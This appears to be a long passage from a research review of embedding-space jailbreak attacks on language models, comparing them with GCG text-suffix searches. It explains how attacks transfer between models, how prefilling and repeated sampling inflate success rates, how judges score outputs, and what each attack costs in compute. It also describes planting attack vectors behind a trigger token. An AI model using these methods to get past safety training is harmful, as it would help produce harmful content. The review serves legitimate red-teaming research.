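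An experiment on image classifiers gives cleaner evidence about the cause. Gupta and colleagues trained ten networks with the same design and data, varying only the random seed. Changes to the images fooled new networks about as often as the networks used to find the changes, or slightly less often. Changes to the internal vectors rarely worked on new networks, though a few made at the first layer had some effect. An attack on internal vectors can therefore fail on a new network even when the design and training data are the same.

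If mismatched coordinates are the cause, vectors should transfer between models with the same coordinates. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 related models. Vectors trained on one copy consistently worked on others, in many cases as well as on the original. When the researchers gave two of these models the same text, the cosine similarity between the models' internal vectors averaged above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

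They also compared the models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange a set of texts in a similar pattern. CKA was above 0.99 for the related models, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent ones. Independent models can score this high because rotating all of a model's vectors doesn't change its CKA score. A high score therefore doesn't show that two models use the same coordinates, and an embedding attack depends on those coordinates.

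An attacker could therefore reuse vectors across the many fine-tuned versions of a popular open-weight model. If a company privately fine-tuned such a model and let customers submit embedding vectors, keeping the new weights secret might not protect the model, because vectors found on the public version could still work. The copies in the experiment had at most 800 steps of extra training, and longer training could move the coordinates further apart.

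### Why text carries over better

An attacker who sends text doesn't need to know the other model's coordinates. Each model looks up the words in its own embedding matrix, and similar training data gives those words a similar meaning in both models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the 2026 version of the study, attributes the advantage of text to a shared tokenizer. But model families often have different tokenizers, so it is more accurate to say that they share the text itself.

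Gupta and colleagues compare their result with about 24% for text suffixes on commercial models, but that number comes from Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper, which measured success differently. Gupta and colleagues' own test of text suffixes is more informative. They used GCG to find suffixes on pairs of models that accept images as well as text, then tried the suffixes on 14 other models, without images and with the same judge. The suffixes often didn't transfer completely, and a single suffix's success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Success was generally higher on models built on the same language model as the attacked pair.

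*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) helps explain the variation. A text jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it was strong on the original model and if the two models processed ordinary prompts in similar ways. To check that similarity was a cause, the researchers trained one model to imitate another on harmless prompts only, and transfer increased. The pattern held across 20 open-weight models and 33 attacks. Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona transferred far more often than those written in a cipher. Text attacks therefore also depend on similarity between models, but similar behavior can be enough, while vectors need matching coordinates.

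### From vectors back to text

An attacker might try to get this advantage by rounding optimized vectors to the nearest tokens. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* tested this with Schwinn and colleagues' attack, using twenty vectors and 200 requests from four benchmarks. An answer counted as a success only if one judge model classified it as harmful and another gave it a high enough harm score. The table compares the rounded vectors with suffixes from the paper's own method, which keeps the vectors near real tokens during the search. It also shows how well those suffixes worked on other models.

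| Model tested | Rounded vectors from Schwinn and colleagues' attack | Suffix found on the same model | Suffix found on Llama 2 | Suffix found on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 6% | 38% | – | 15% |
| Vicuna | 19% | 63% | 24.5% | – |
| Falcon | 19.5% | 54.5% | 13% | 15.5% |
| Mistral | 30% | 67% | 38.5% | 43% |
| MPT | 20.5% | 52% | 14.5% | 19.5% |

The rates for rounded vectors are low but not zero, and the paper gives no rates for the requests alone. Some of these successes would probably have happened without the attack, especially on Mistral, which refuses few requests to begin with. Suffixes transferred from Llama 2 and Vicuna did worse on Falcon and MPT than the rounded vectors did, so their success rates of 13% to 19.5% are weak evidence that they had any effect there.

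Rounding probably fails here for the same reason it fails when the attack changes the request in place. If the appended vectors stay close to where they started, as the attacked vectors did in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, rounding returns the initial string of twenty identical characters.

*SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) describes how an attacker who distributes a copy of the model can also store the optimized vectors in its embedding matrix as the entries for a trigger token, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Anyone can then supply the vectors by typing the trigger as ordinary text, but only to the altered copy. To produce text that doesn't depend on such a copy, Schwinn and colleagues had an attacked model write jailbreaks, which worked in 43.6% of cases.

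## How success is counted and what the reported rates mean

In the NeurIPS version of their study, Schwinn and colleagues report that individual embedding attacks succeeded on 100% of requests to every model they attacked. These models included Llama 3 70B, which has almost nine times as many weights as Llama 3 8B, and two models hardened with circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its internal representations of harmful requests. Later tests of similar attacks found success rates from 17% to nearly 100%, and much of this variation comes from how researchers defined success.

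To measure the 100%, Schwinn and colleagues ran each attack for 200 iterations. Every 10 iterations, the model generated 100 tokens, or about 75 words, and a judge model labeled the text harmful or harmless. The judge was HarmBench's classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned for this task. A request counted as a success if the judge labeled any of its 20 outputs harmful. Attacks on the hardened models ran for 2,000 iterations with an output judged every 100, so each request again had 20 outputs. A 100% success rate means that the judge labeled at least one output harmful for every request, but most of the outputs may have been harmless.

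### Twenty chances per request

Schwinn and colleagues call this measure the cumulative success rate. Suppose there are $N$ requests with $n$ outputs each, and let $s_{ik}$ be 1 if output $k$ for request $i$ counts as harmful and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{cumulative success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{1 \le k \le n} s_{ik}$$

They introduced the measure for models trained to forget something, arguing that such a model has failed if it reveals the information even once. They apply the same argument to harmful answers. The measure suits an attacker who can generate many outputs and keep the best one, though the attacker still has to recognize which one is best.

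A cumulative rate can be far higher than the rate for single outputs. If each output succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ outputs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{n}$$

With $p$ at 20%, 20 outputs give a cumulative rate of 98.8%. Even with $p$ at 5%, they give 64%.

The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless outputs as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. After 20 outputs per request, it would count the attack as successful on about a third of requests even if the model never wrote anything harmful.

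In practice, the outputs of one attack are not independent, because they come from successive points in a single optimization run and some requests are harder than others. If an attack always worked on a fifth of requests and never on the rest, the single-output rate and the cumulative rate would both be 20%. A cumulative rate of 100% rules that case out, but it means only that each request had at least one success in 20 outputs, so the single-output rate could be as low as 5%.

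The preprint shows how large the gap can be, because Schwinn and colleagues also scored the model's response at the first iteration that triggered the target. The table gives both rates for Llama 2 7B on the 520 AdvBench requests.

| Attacked vectors | First compliant response | Any of 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| 20 | 68.5% | 100% |

With one vector, about 55 of the 520 requests failed on all 20 tries. If the tries had been independent, each with a 53.8% chance of success, every request would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. A one-vector attack therefore evidently fails on some requests however many outputs the researchers check. On the preprint's other three models, at least 93% of the first compliant responses counted as successes, so checking more outputs made little difference.

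Repeated tries can also succeed without an attack. In the preprint's Harry Potter test, Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question from the model trained to forget the books, using a setting that made its word choices more random. On average, only 3.6% of the answers were correct, but 27.8% of the questions got at least one correct answer. The best universal attack, also with 100 tries per question, recovered 25.5% of the answers when the researchers read only the model's final layer. It recovered 30.9% when they also read the earlier layers, which gave each question many more chances at a correct answer.

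Plain sampling did about as well as the attack when both had the same number of tries. The comparison favors sampling somewhat, because the researchers tried five randomness settings on the same questions and reported the best result. But it shows that a cumulative success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate from the same number of tries without an attack.

Two of the 2026 studies include such a baseline for refusals. Dubey and colleagues ran each request 20 times without an attack. Their baseline shows that repetition alone could explain a perfect score on Mistral 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with five ordinary queries per request.

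### What the supplied opening contributes

According to the appendices of both versions, the model generated its 100 tokens with the target already in its context, which amounts to prefilling. The reported rates therefore combine the effects of embedding optimization and prefilling, and separating them requires four measurements on the same requests.

| | Model writes its own opening | Researcher supplies the opening |
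|---|---|---|
| No attacked vectors | How often the model complies anyway | Effect of prefilling alone |
| Attacked vectors | Effect of the vectors alone | What Schwinn and colleagues measured |

If prefilling and the optimized vectors together worked on every request, the vectors' contribution would depend on how often prefilling worked alone. The vectors would account for half of the successes if prefilling alone worked on 50% of the requests, but only 5% if it worked on 95%.

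Schwinn and colleagues don't report the rate for prefilling alone, but other researchers' results, including Qi and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, suggest it could be high. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested prefilling with the affirmative targets that HarmBench supplies for its requests, the same kind of opening that the NeurIPS study used. Each model was given the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens and continued from there. The success rate averaged 49.6% over five models and all five lengths. The paper's own defense cut this average to 21.7%, but the defended version of Llama 3 8B still complied in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases.

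These rates are based on a single try per request. When Struppek and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of several openings worked, success rates were close to 100% for most of the recent models they tested. An attacker who can freely choose the opening can therefore match the embedding attack's headline rate on many models without optimizing anything.

Prefilling is a less likely explanation for the results on the two hardened models. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced them, tested prefilling and embedding attacks separately. Circuit breaking reduced compliance with harmful requests by an average of 87% on Mistral 7B and 90% on Llama 3 8B, over a range of attacks that included both. One attack could still have had a high success rate despite these averages, but there is no sign that prefilling alone came close to 100% on these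 models.

There is also reason to think that individual attacks would work without a supplied opening. They triggered the target affirmative response after nine iterations on average, and the first of the 20 checks came at iteration 10. The model would usually have written the target by itself by then, so supplying it would have changed little. The preprint's 68.5% is especially useful here because it was measured when the model first produced the target.

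Even if the vectors work unaided, they may only make the model start its answer with "Sure, here is". Anyone who can run the attack can also easily type those words into the start of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. The vectors are useful to an attacker only if they produce answers that prefilling doesn't, and a tester needs the success rate of prefilling alone to find out whether they do.

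### Refusal phrases and judge models

Researchers also have to decide whether an output is harmful. The preprint uses keyword scoring, which Zou and colleagues had used for GCG. A program searches the output for stock refusal phrases, such as "Sorry" or "I can't assist", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none.

This rule can count a useless answer as a success and a useful one as a refusal. In the kitten example, "Sure, here is a name for it: name name name" counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. "Call her Pebble, but remember that naming kittens is illegal" gives the user what they wanted, but it counts as a refusal if "illegal" is on the list. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error in the preprint.

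A judge model classifies each output as harmful or not, but the result depends on the judge's instructions. Dubey and colleagues' judge, for example, accepted partial answers. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash divide its confidence among four categories: refusal, harmless redirection, nonsense and harmful compliance. They counted an attack as successful if harmful compliance received more than 0.6, a cutoff they chose by comparing the model's labels with human ones. They warn that a judge with no category for nonsense might label the garbled output of a circuit-breaking model as harmful.

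Output length also matters. A judge that sees only 75 words after a compliant opening can tell whether the model has started to help, but often not whether it would have finished. Under keyword scoring, cutting outputs short raises the success rate because it removes later disclaimers that would have counted as refusals.

### Both kinds of scoring on the same answers

*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, which Li and colleagues published in April 2026, scored the same responses both ways. They attacked four models with 3 to 7 billion weights, using 520 requests from AdvBench and 320 from HarmBench. Each attack produced one final response per request, which the model wrote without a supplied opening. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then read the full response, and a request counted as a success only if both judged the response harmful. Their instructions were to accept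 partial information if someone could act on it, and to reject refusals, general information, nonsense and off-topic answers.

The table compares Schwinn and colleagues' attack, which appends vectors to the request, with Li and colleagues' own attack, which changes the request's vectors in place.

| Requests | Model | Appended, keywords | Appended, both judges | In place, keywords | In place, both judges |
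|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Vicuna 7B | 69.81% | 46.15% | 70.58% | 78.65% |
| AdvBench | Llama 2 7B | 40.58% | 49.23% | 59.62% | 71.73% |
| AdvBench | Qwen3 4B | 18.85% | 18.27% | 38.65% | 72.69% |
| AdvBench | Llama 3.2 3B | 82.69% | 18.08% | 88.27% | 75.58% |
| HarmBench | Vicuna 7B | 80.00% | 33.44% | 90.94% | 49.69% |
| HarmBench | Llama 2 7B | 66.56% | 39.38% | 82.81% | 45.62% |
| HarmBench | Qwen3 4B | 47.19% | 24.06% | 70.31% | 37.50% |
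| HarmBench | Llama 3.2 3B | 92.19% | 16.88% | 93.75% | 50.00% |

According to the judges, the appended attack succeeded on 18% to 49% of the AdvBench requests and 17% to 39% of the HarmBench ones. Its success rate was higher than GCG's in six of the eight comparisons and lower in the two on Llama 3.2. The in-place attack had a higher success rate than both in all eight.

The two scoring methods gave very different results for the appended attack on Llama 3.2. On AdvBench, 82.69% of the responses contained no refusal phrase, but both judges found only 18.08% harmful. This difference is much larger than the uncertainty from the choice of requests, which gives the judges' figure a 95% confidence interval of 14.8% to 21.5%.

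Requiring both judges to call a response harmful accounts for some of the gap. The two judges gave different verdicts on 21.7% of these responses, the highest rate of disagreement in the study. If one harmful verdict were enough, the success rate would be about 40%, still less than half of the keyword figure. Across the study, the judges agreed on 88% of responses. The in-place attack ranked first whether Li and colleagues used each judge alone, required both to find a response harmful, or accepted a harmful verdict from either one.

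Keyword scoring underestimated the in-place attack on Qwen3, where the rate on AdvBench was 38.65% by keywords and 72.69% by the judges. Over all models and both sets of requests, the two errors occurred at these rates:

| Attack | No refusal phrase, but both judges said safe | Refusal phrase, but both judges said harmful |
|---|---|---|
| In place | 19.0% | 21.8% |
| Appended vectors | 32.7% | 14.6% |
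| GCG | 32.0% | 8.0% |

Li and colleagues reviewed the disagreements by hand. The harmless responses that keyword scoring had counted as successes included off-topic lists, endless repetition and refusals in other languages.

The harmful responses that were miscounted as refusals typically ended with a disclaimer or used a word such as "dangerous" or "unethical" in otherwise usable instructions. This error probably affected the in-place attack more, because more of its responses contained real content that a warning could accompany. Li and colleagues did not count how often each type occurred.

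These results make the preprint's keyword scores hard to interpret. A reader can't assume they are too high, because keyword scoring gave a lower rate than the judges did for the appended attack on Llama 2 with AdvBench, the same model and requests that the preprint used.

### How fair the 2026 comparison is

Li and colleagues say that this comparison isolates the effect of placement, but the published figures don't show that placement alone makes the difference, because only the in-place attack could retry failed requests. On Llama 2 with AdvBench, the in-place attack had a keyword success rate of 21.73% after one pass and 59.62% after four, compared with 40.58% for the appended attack. After one pass, the in-place attack was behind the appended one in six of the eight comparisons, and both exceptions were on Qwen3. Li and colleagues report these intermediate results only by keywords, so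 the in-place attack might still have led after one pass by the judges' standard.

Between passes, the attack checked for keywords and retried a request only if the latest response contained a refusal phrase. It therefore stopped early on requests that had received an empty or irrelevant answer, and ran extra passes on some that had already received a harmful one. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that the judges used to score the final results would not also guide the attack. They expect a separate, better classifier would raise the success rate.

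The set of requests also made a large difference. The in-place attack averaged 74.7% on AdvBench and 45.7% on HarmBench. It failed on all four models for 36.2% of the HarmBench requests but only 4.6% of the AdvBench ones. Li and colleagues suggest that HarmBench contains a core of requests that every model resists. The scoring may also contribute, because the judges' instructions concentrate on physical harm, illegal activity and weapons, while some of HarmBench's text requests are for copyrighted lyrics and book passages. A model could comply with one of these requests and still be judged "safe".

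### Why other tests report higher rates

The random-noise study by Dubey and colleagues also tested appended vectors, on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. The success rate averaged 81% across six models, from 58% on Llama 3.1 8B to 100% on SmolLM3. On the three models that refused most requests without an attack, the vectors raised the average success rate from 12% to 76%.

On Mistral 7B, however, the attack lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 99% to 70%. The model already answered almost everything without the attack, so the vectors could do little but degrade its answers.

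Dubey and colleagues also counted a request as a success if any of 20 runs worked, but this rule was less generous than the same rule in the NeurIPS study by Schwinn and colleagues. All 20 of Dubey's runs used the same finished vectors and differed only in the random choice of tokens, so they typically gave the same kind of response. Schwinn and colleagues tested 20 different sets of vectors from one optimization run, which gave them a much better chance of finding one that worked.

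Easley and Farquhar report the highest rates outside Schwinn and colleagues' work. Their unrestricted attacks succeeded almost every time, and even the version that ignored small gradient entries succeeded on 95.3% of requests to Gemma 2 9B and 93.8% of those to Llama 3.1 8B. Dubey and colleagues report a rate of 58% for appended vectors on Llama 3.1 8B.

Easley and Farquhar's attack had several advantages. It changed every vector in the request, ran for 500 steps and targeted the first 16 tokens of a prewritten harmful response. Those tokens can include the start of the answer, whereas the standard affirmative target only restates the request. The two studies also used different requests and judges.

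Tuning an attack can affect its reported success rate as much as any of these factors. The circuit-breaking paper's embedding attack succeeded on 9.6% of requests to the hardened Llama 3 8B. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) found that this attack was very sensitive to its step size. The paper repeated the test with a different optimizer and starting point, then also counted a request as a success if any of several generations worked.

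| Hardened model | Original attack | New optimizer and starting point | Several generations counted as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.6% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | – | 57.2% | 100% |

On Llama 3 8B, the reported success rate rose from 9.6% to 100%. Better optimization added 42 percentage points, and the more generous count added another 48. The original rate made the model look far safer than it was. The final rate is also misleading, because about half of the requests still failed under the stricter count.

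The same problem could affect the low rates from 2026. Li and colleagues used the appended attack as a baseline for their own method, as did Dubey and colleagues, so both teams had less reason to look for the attack's best settings. A low rate in such a comparison is weak evidence that the attack can't do better.

Most of these studies include Llama 2 7B, so it allows the closest comparison of their methods. All the rates in the table are for individual attacks with appended vectors.

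| Study | Requests | Opening supplied | Outputs counted | Scoring | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues, preprint | AdvBench | Yes | 1 | Keywords | 68.5% |
| Schwinn and colleagues, preprint | AdvBench | Yes | 20 | Keywords | 100% |
| Schwinn and colleagues, NeurIPS | HarmBench, standard | Yes | 20 | One judge | 100% |
| Li and colleagues | AdvBench | No | 1 | Keywords | 40.6% |
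| Li and colleagues | AdvBench | No | 1 | Two judges | 49.2% |
| Li and colleagues | HarmBench, all text | No | 1 | Two judges | 39.4% |

The first and fourth rows have the same model, requests and type of scoring, and each counts a single output. The 28-point difference between them must come from something else, such as output length, sampling randomness or attack settings. The supplied opening is a less likely cause, since the model in the first row had already begun to produce the target. The difference between 40% or 50% and 100% is easier to explain, because counting success in any of 20 outputs raised the rate by over 30 points in the preprint and by 48 in the test on the hardened Llama 3 8B.

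### Fluent, toxic and correct answers

A response can be labeled harmful and still be of poor quality, so Schwinn and colleagues also measured the perplexity and toxicity of the responses, excluding the request and the target. The NeurIPS version and the preprint report identical test statistics for the models that appear in both, so they appear to describe the same experiment.

The attack lowered perplexity. It also significantly raised toxicity, as scored by toxic-bert, for Llama 2 and Mistral. The preprint also reports a significant increase for LlamaGuard, a model made to screen conversations for harmful content. Vicuna's toxicity did not change significantly ($p = 0.73$), even though the attack's cumulative success rate on it was close to 100%.

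The two Vicuna results are consistent. Toxic-bert detects explicit language and, according to the preprint, often misses subtler harm, so calm, polite instructions for a crime would receive a low score. Vicuna may also have given similar answers to some of the requests without an attack. Schwinn and colleagues found that selecting responses with low perplexity and high toxicity was a good way to find probably harmful ones, but this filter would miss the calm instructions.

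None of these measures checks whether an answer is correct. Schwinn and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that they did not test whether the affirmative target makes a model fabricate more. It plausibly could, since the attack optimizes for agreement to answer, whether or not the model can answer correctly. A judge model may well label confident but wrong instructions as harmful. Dubey and colleagues checked the unsafe labels by hand, but this could also miss wrong answers unless the reader is an expert on every subject in the benchmark.

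The Harry Potter questions avoid this problem because each has a known answer. The original Llama 2 model answered 34.5% of them correctly in a single try. According to the preprint, when an attack triggered the affirmative response in the version trained to forget the books, a single output contained the right answer only 9.7% of the time on average. Some of the shortfall must come from the training to forget, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary chat models. To measure the rate for those models, a tester could train one to refuse harmless questions with known answers, then compare its accuracy under attack with its accuracy before the training.

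## Cost compared with searching for a text suffix

An embedding attack and GCG lower the same kind of loss, and both begin each iteration by computing a gradient. The embedding attack then uses the gradient to adjust its vectors slightly, while GCG has to find real tokens that lower the loss, mainly by testing hundreds of candidates per iteration. A full GCG run therefore usually needs hundreds or thousands of times as much computation, although the ratio depends heavily on when each attack stops.

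### One iteration of GCG

Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of twenty tokens to the kitten request on a Llama 3 model. Each position could hold any of 128,000 tokens, so there are about 2.6 million ways to swap a single token. With the settings that Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, used, one iteration goes as follows:

1. The software runs the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient of the loss at each suffix position.
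2. It uses the gradient to estimate how each swap would change the loss, and shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 5,120 swaps in all.
3. It picks 512 swaps from the shortlist at random.
4. It runs the model on each of the 512 new suffixes and computes the actual loss.
5. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts the next iteration from there.

The estimate in the second stage is the first-order formula from the embedding attack, applied to a jump between two tokens. If $g_i$ is the gradient at position $i$, $w_u$ the embedding vector of the current token and $w_v$ that of its replacement, then

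$$\text{estimated change in loss} = (w_v - w_u) \cdot g_i$$

One multiplication by the embedding matrix gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, which takes very little compute. But the estimate is unreliable over distances as large as those between token embeddings. The table gives an invented example for the kitten request, where the loss starts at 9.95.

| Swap | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
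|---|---|---|
| A | 8.7 | 10.4 |
| B | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| C | 9.4 | 9.9 |

GCG would keep swap B. An attacker who trusted the gradient would have chosen swap A and made the loss worse.

Most of the compute goes to these tests. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller version of GCG, with 128 candidates per iteration, and counted the gradient as three forward passes. Even then, the gradient made up only about 2% of the search's compute. With 512 candidates, it would be about 0.6%.

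*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that GCG depends little on an accurate gradient. When a rough prediction replaced the gradient, GCG's success rate on HarmBench went from 49.4% to 50.9% on Qwen2.5 3B and from 17.2% to 19.4% on Llama 2 7B, both changes well within the margin of error. In a ten-step attack on the embedding vectors of Qwen2.5 3B, the same kind of replacement cut the success rate from 72.1% to 18.7%. GCG tests each swap before making it, so a poor suggestion wastes only one test. An embedding attack follows the gradient without checking the result, so errors can build up from step to step.

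### Counting operations

Researchers often measure computation by the number of additions and multiplications, because this doesn't depend on the hardware. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token. For a model with 8 billion weights and a sequence of 100 tokens, that makes

$$2 \times 8 \text{ billion} \times 100 = 1.6 \text{ trillion operations}$$

In training, the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the values passing between layers. An embedding attack can skip the weight gradients, which roughly halves the number of operations in the backward pass. One embedding step then takes about 3.2 trillion operations, compared with 4.8 trillion if the software computes the weight gradients anyway.

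For Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG step takes 330 trillion operations, about a hundred times as many as one step of an embedding attack. The two figures assume different sequence lengths. Testing 512 candidates on 100 tokens each would take about 820 trillion operations, but the software can reuse its calculations for the unchanged start of the prompt, and Beyer and colleagues allow for savings of this sort. An embedding attack that optimizes vectors appended to the request could also reuse its calculations for the request, and the ratio would then be closer to 250.

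GCG commonly runs for 500 steps of 330 trillion operations each, or 165,000 trillion operations in total. The table compares this total with embedding attacks of three different lengths, which use 3.2 trillion operations per step.

| Embedding steps | What the number represents | Trillion operations | GCG's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Average needed to trigger the target | 29 | 5,700 |
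| 200 | Full run on an ordinary chat model | 640 | 260 |
| 2,000 | Full run on a model hardened with circuit breaking | 6,400 | 26 |

The ratio of several thousand applies only if the embedding attack stops as soon as the model begins to comply and GCG uses its whole budget. The 100% success rates in the NeurIPS study come from the full runs in the other two rows. Even the 2,000 steps for a hardened model would take less compute than a standard GCG run. Schwinn and colleagues report that none of the text attacks they tried got past circuit breaking.

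### Measured running times

In October 2023, Schwinn and colleagues reported that the attack needed 8.8 forward and backward passes on average to trigger the target on Llama 2 7B. They called this several orders of magnitude faster than the text attacks of the time. In their February 2024 preprint, they wrote that GCG needs "multiple orders of magnitude more compute", and gave this as a reason for comparing their attack with fine-tuning rather than with GCG.

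The NeurIPS version does include running times for text attacks. The table shows the average number of seconds per attack.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Hardened Mistral 7B | Hardened Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| AutoDAN, which evolves a population of written prompts | 213 | 231 | 223 | 243 | 256 |
| PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt | 254 | 250 | 251 | 256 | 271 |
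| GCG | 1,342 | 1,338 | 1,332 | 1,337 | 1,405 |
| Adaptive attack, which uses a handmade template for each model | 2,036 | 2,216 | 1,996 | – | – |

GCG took 1,000 to 1,200 times as long as the embedding attack. AutoDAN and PAIR took about 200 times as long, so comparing embedding attacks with GCG alone exaggerates their speed advantage over text attacks in general.

The embedding times almost certainly don't cover the full runs. The attacks on hardened models had 2,000 iterations instead of 200 but took only slightly longer. The experiments ran on Nvidia A100 chips, which can each perform at most about 312 trillion operations per second. At 100 tokens per sequence, 2,000 iterations would take four of these chips at least five seconds, but the table lists 1.4 seconds. The times would fit attacks that stop at their first success, after about nine iterations. If nine iterations take 1.2 seconds,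 200 would take about 27 seconds, and GCG would then be only about 50 times slower.

The ratio of running times is also smaller than the ratio of 5,700 from the operation counts, probably mostly because GCG uses the chip more fully. GCG can test many candidates in parallel. Its 500 steps, at 330 trillion operations each, take 1,340 seconds, which is 123 trillion operations per second. The embedding attack's nine steps take 1.2 seconds but average only 24 trillion operations per second, because processing one short sequence leaves much of the chip unused. An attacker with many requests could recover some of that speed by working on several at once.

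### How soon a text search succeeds

A fixed budget of 500 steps makes GCG look slow on models that it can jailbreak much sooner. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore generated an answer after every step, checked whether it was harmful, and stopped at the first one that was. Within ten steps, their version of GCG succeeded on 73% of HarmBench requests to Qwen2.5 7B and 54% of those to the final version of Tulu 3 8B, an openly developed chat model. By their formula for compute, ten steps on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 2,100 trillion operations, roughly 70 times as many as nine embedding steps.

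Some of these successes may have little to do with the search, since each request had up to ten chances to get a harmful answer. Other models also took longer to jailbreak, with GCG reaching only 36% on Qwen3 4B in ten steps. Still, the experiment shows the gap on weakly defended models more fairly than a comparison with 500 steps does.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested a much simpler attack, which wraps the request in a template chosen at random from eight ready-made jailbreaks. On Qwen2.5 7B and the final Tulu 3 model, it reached a 50% success rate with about 23 to 26 trillion operations per request, including the judge's work. That is about as much compute as nine embedding steps, and it produces text that anyone can paste. Text attacks therefore need a lot of compute mainly when ready-made prompts fail and the attacker has to search the vocabulary for a suffix.

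Of the two text attacks, GCG is more affected by model size. It needed about 20 times as much compute to reach 50% on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-weight one, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as much.

### Finding an input and sampling answers

An attack needs compute both to find an input and to generate answers from it until one is harmful. A GCG step takes about as much compute as sampling 90 answers of 256 tokens each, yet a standard GCG run generates only one answer, at the end. Beyer and colleagues tested whether attackers would do better to search less and sample more.

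The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the first 100 HarmBench requests. A request counted as a success if a judge model scored any answer to it above 0.5 for harm. The operation counts come from scaling up the study's figures for one step and one answer.

| GCG steps | Answers sampled | Trillion operations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 190 | 46% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 3,800 | 65% |
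| 5 | 1 | 1,650 | 22% |
| 5 | 50 | 1,840 | 46% |
| 250 | 1 | 82,500 | 37% |
| 250 | 50 | 82,700 | 79% |

Asking the model directly 50 times worked better than running GCG for 250 steps and sampling one answer, and it used over 400 times less compute. Running GCG for five steps first did not improve the success rate from 50 answers. The 250-step search did help, but after running it, an attacker could more than double the success rate by sampling 49 more answers, with almost no extra compute.

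When people checked answers the judge had labeled harmful in the single-answer runs, they agreed only 59% of the time. Correcting for these mistakes lowered the success rates of single-answer runs more than those of 50-answer runs, because most successful 50-answer runs had several harmful answers. The advantage of sampling therefore does not come from giving the judge more chances to make a mistake.

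Sampling was far less effective against strong defenses. On the Llama 3 model hardened with circuit breaking, sampling 50 answers after 250 GCG steps succeeded on only 11% of requests. An embedding attack can add the most on models like this one, where text attacks that use little compute mostly fail.

An embedding attack, by contrast, uses slightly more compute to generate a 256-token answer (3.8 trillion operations) than to run one search step (3.2 trillion). Judging can take even more. A judge with 13 billion weights uses about 7.8 trillion operations to read 300 tokens, so judging 20 outputs takes 156 trillion, over five times as many as a nine-step search. A figure for the search alone would therefore leave out most of the compute needed to produce and check answers this way.

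*AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a software toolbox that separately records how many times a text or embedding attack runs the model, how long the attack takes and how many operations it uses. Counting only model runs would be misleading, because a forward pass over a short suffix takes much less computation than generating a long answer.

The toolbox also corrects errors that made GCG look weaker than it is. GCG works directly with token numbers, so it can produce a sequence of tokens that no typed text would produce. For example, if the last token of the request and the first token of the suffix spell a common word together, the tokenizer may merge them into one token, and the model receives a different input from the one GCG tested. Earlier software checked the suffix by itself and missed such merges. Fixing this and other problems with token handling raised GCG's success rate by up to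 28% on some models. Embedding attacks avoid these problems because their vectors never pass through the tokenizer, so their advantage over GCG in older studies may be partly due to faulty GCG software.

### Faster searches since 2023

One way to make a text search cheaper is to use gradient descent for most of it and convert to text along the way. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, represent each suffix position as a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1:

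$$e_i = \sum_{v} a_{iv}\, w_v, \qquad a_{iv} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{v} a_{iv} = 1$$

Here $a_{iv}$ is the weight of token $v$ at position $i$. After each gradient step, the method adjusts the weights to satisfy these conditions again, which sets many weights to zero. A further adjustment pushes each mixture towards a single token. The method then takes the token with the largest weight at each position, measures the loss of the resulting text, and keeps the text with the lowest loss so far. In one example on Falcon 7B, it narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about ten.

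Each iteration needs one gradient and one test instead of hundreds of tests. On Vicuna 7B, the method ran 28.2 iterations per second, compared with 0.3 for GCG. But it reached the same result at most ten times faster, so it needed many more iterations. The measurement favors the new method, because Geisler and colleagues ran it on 25 requests in parallel and divided the time among them.

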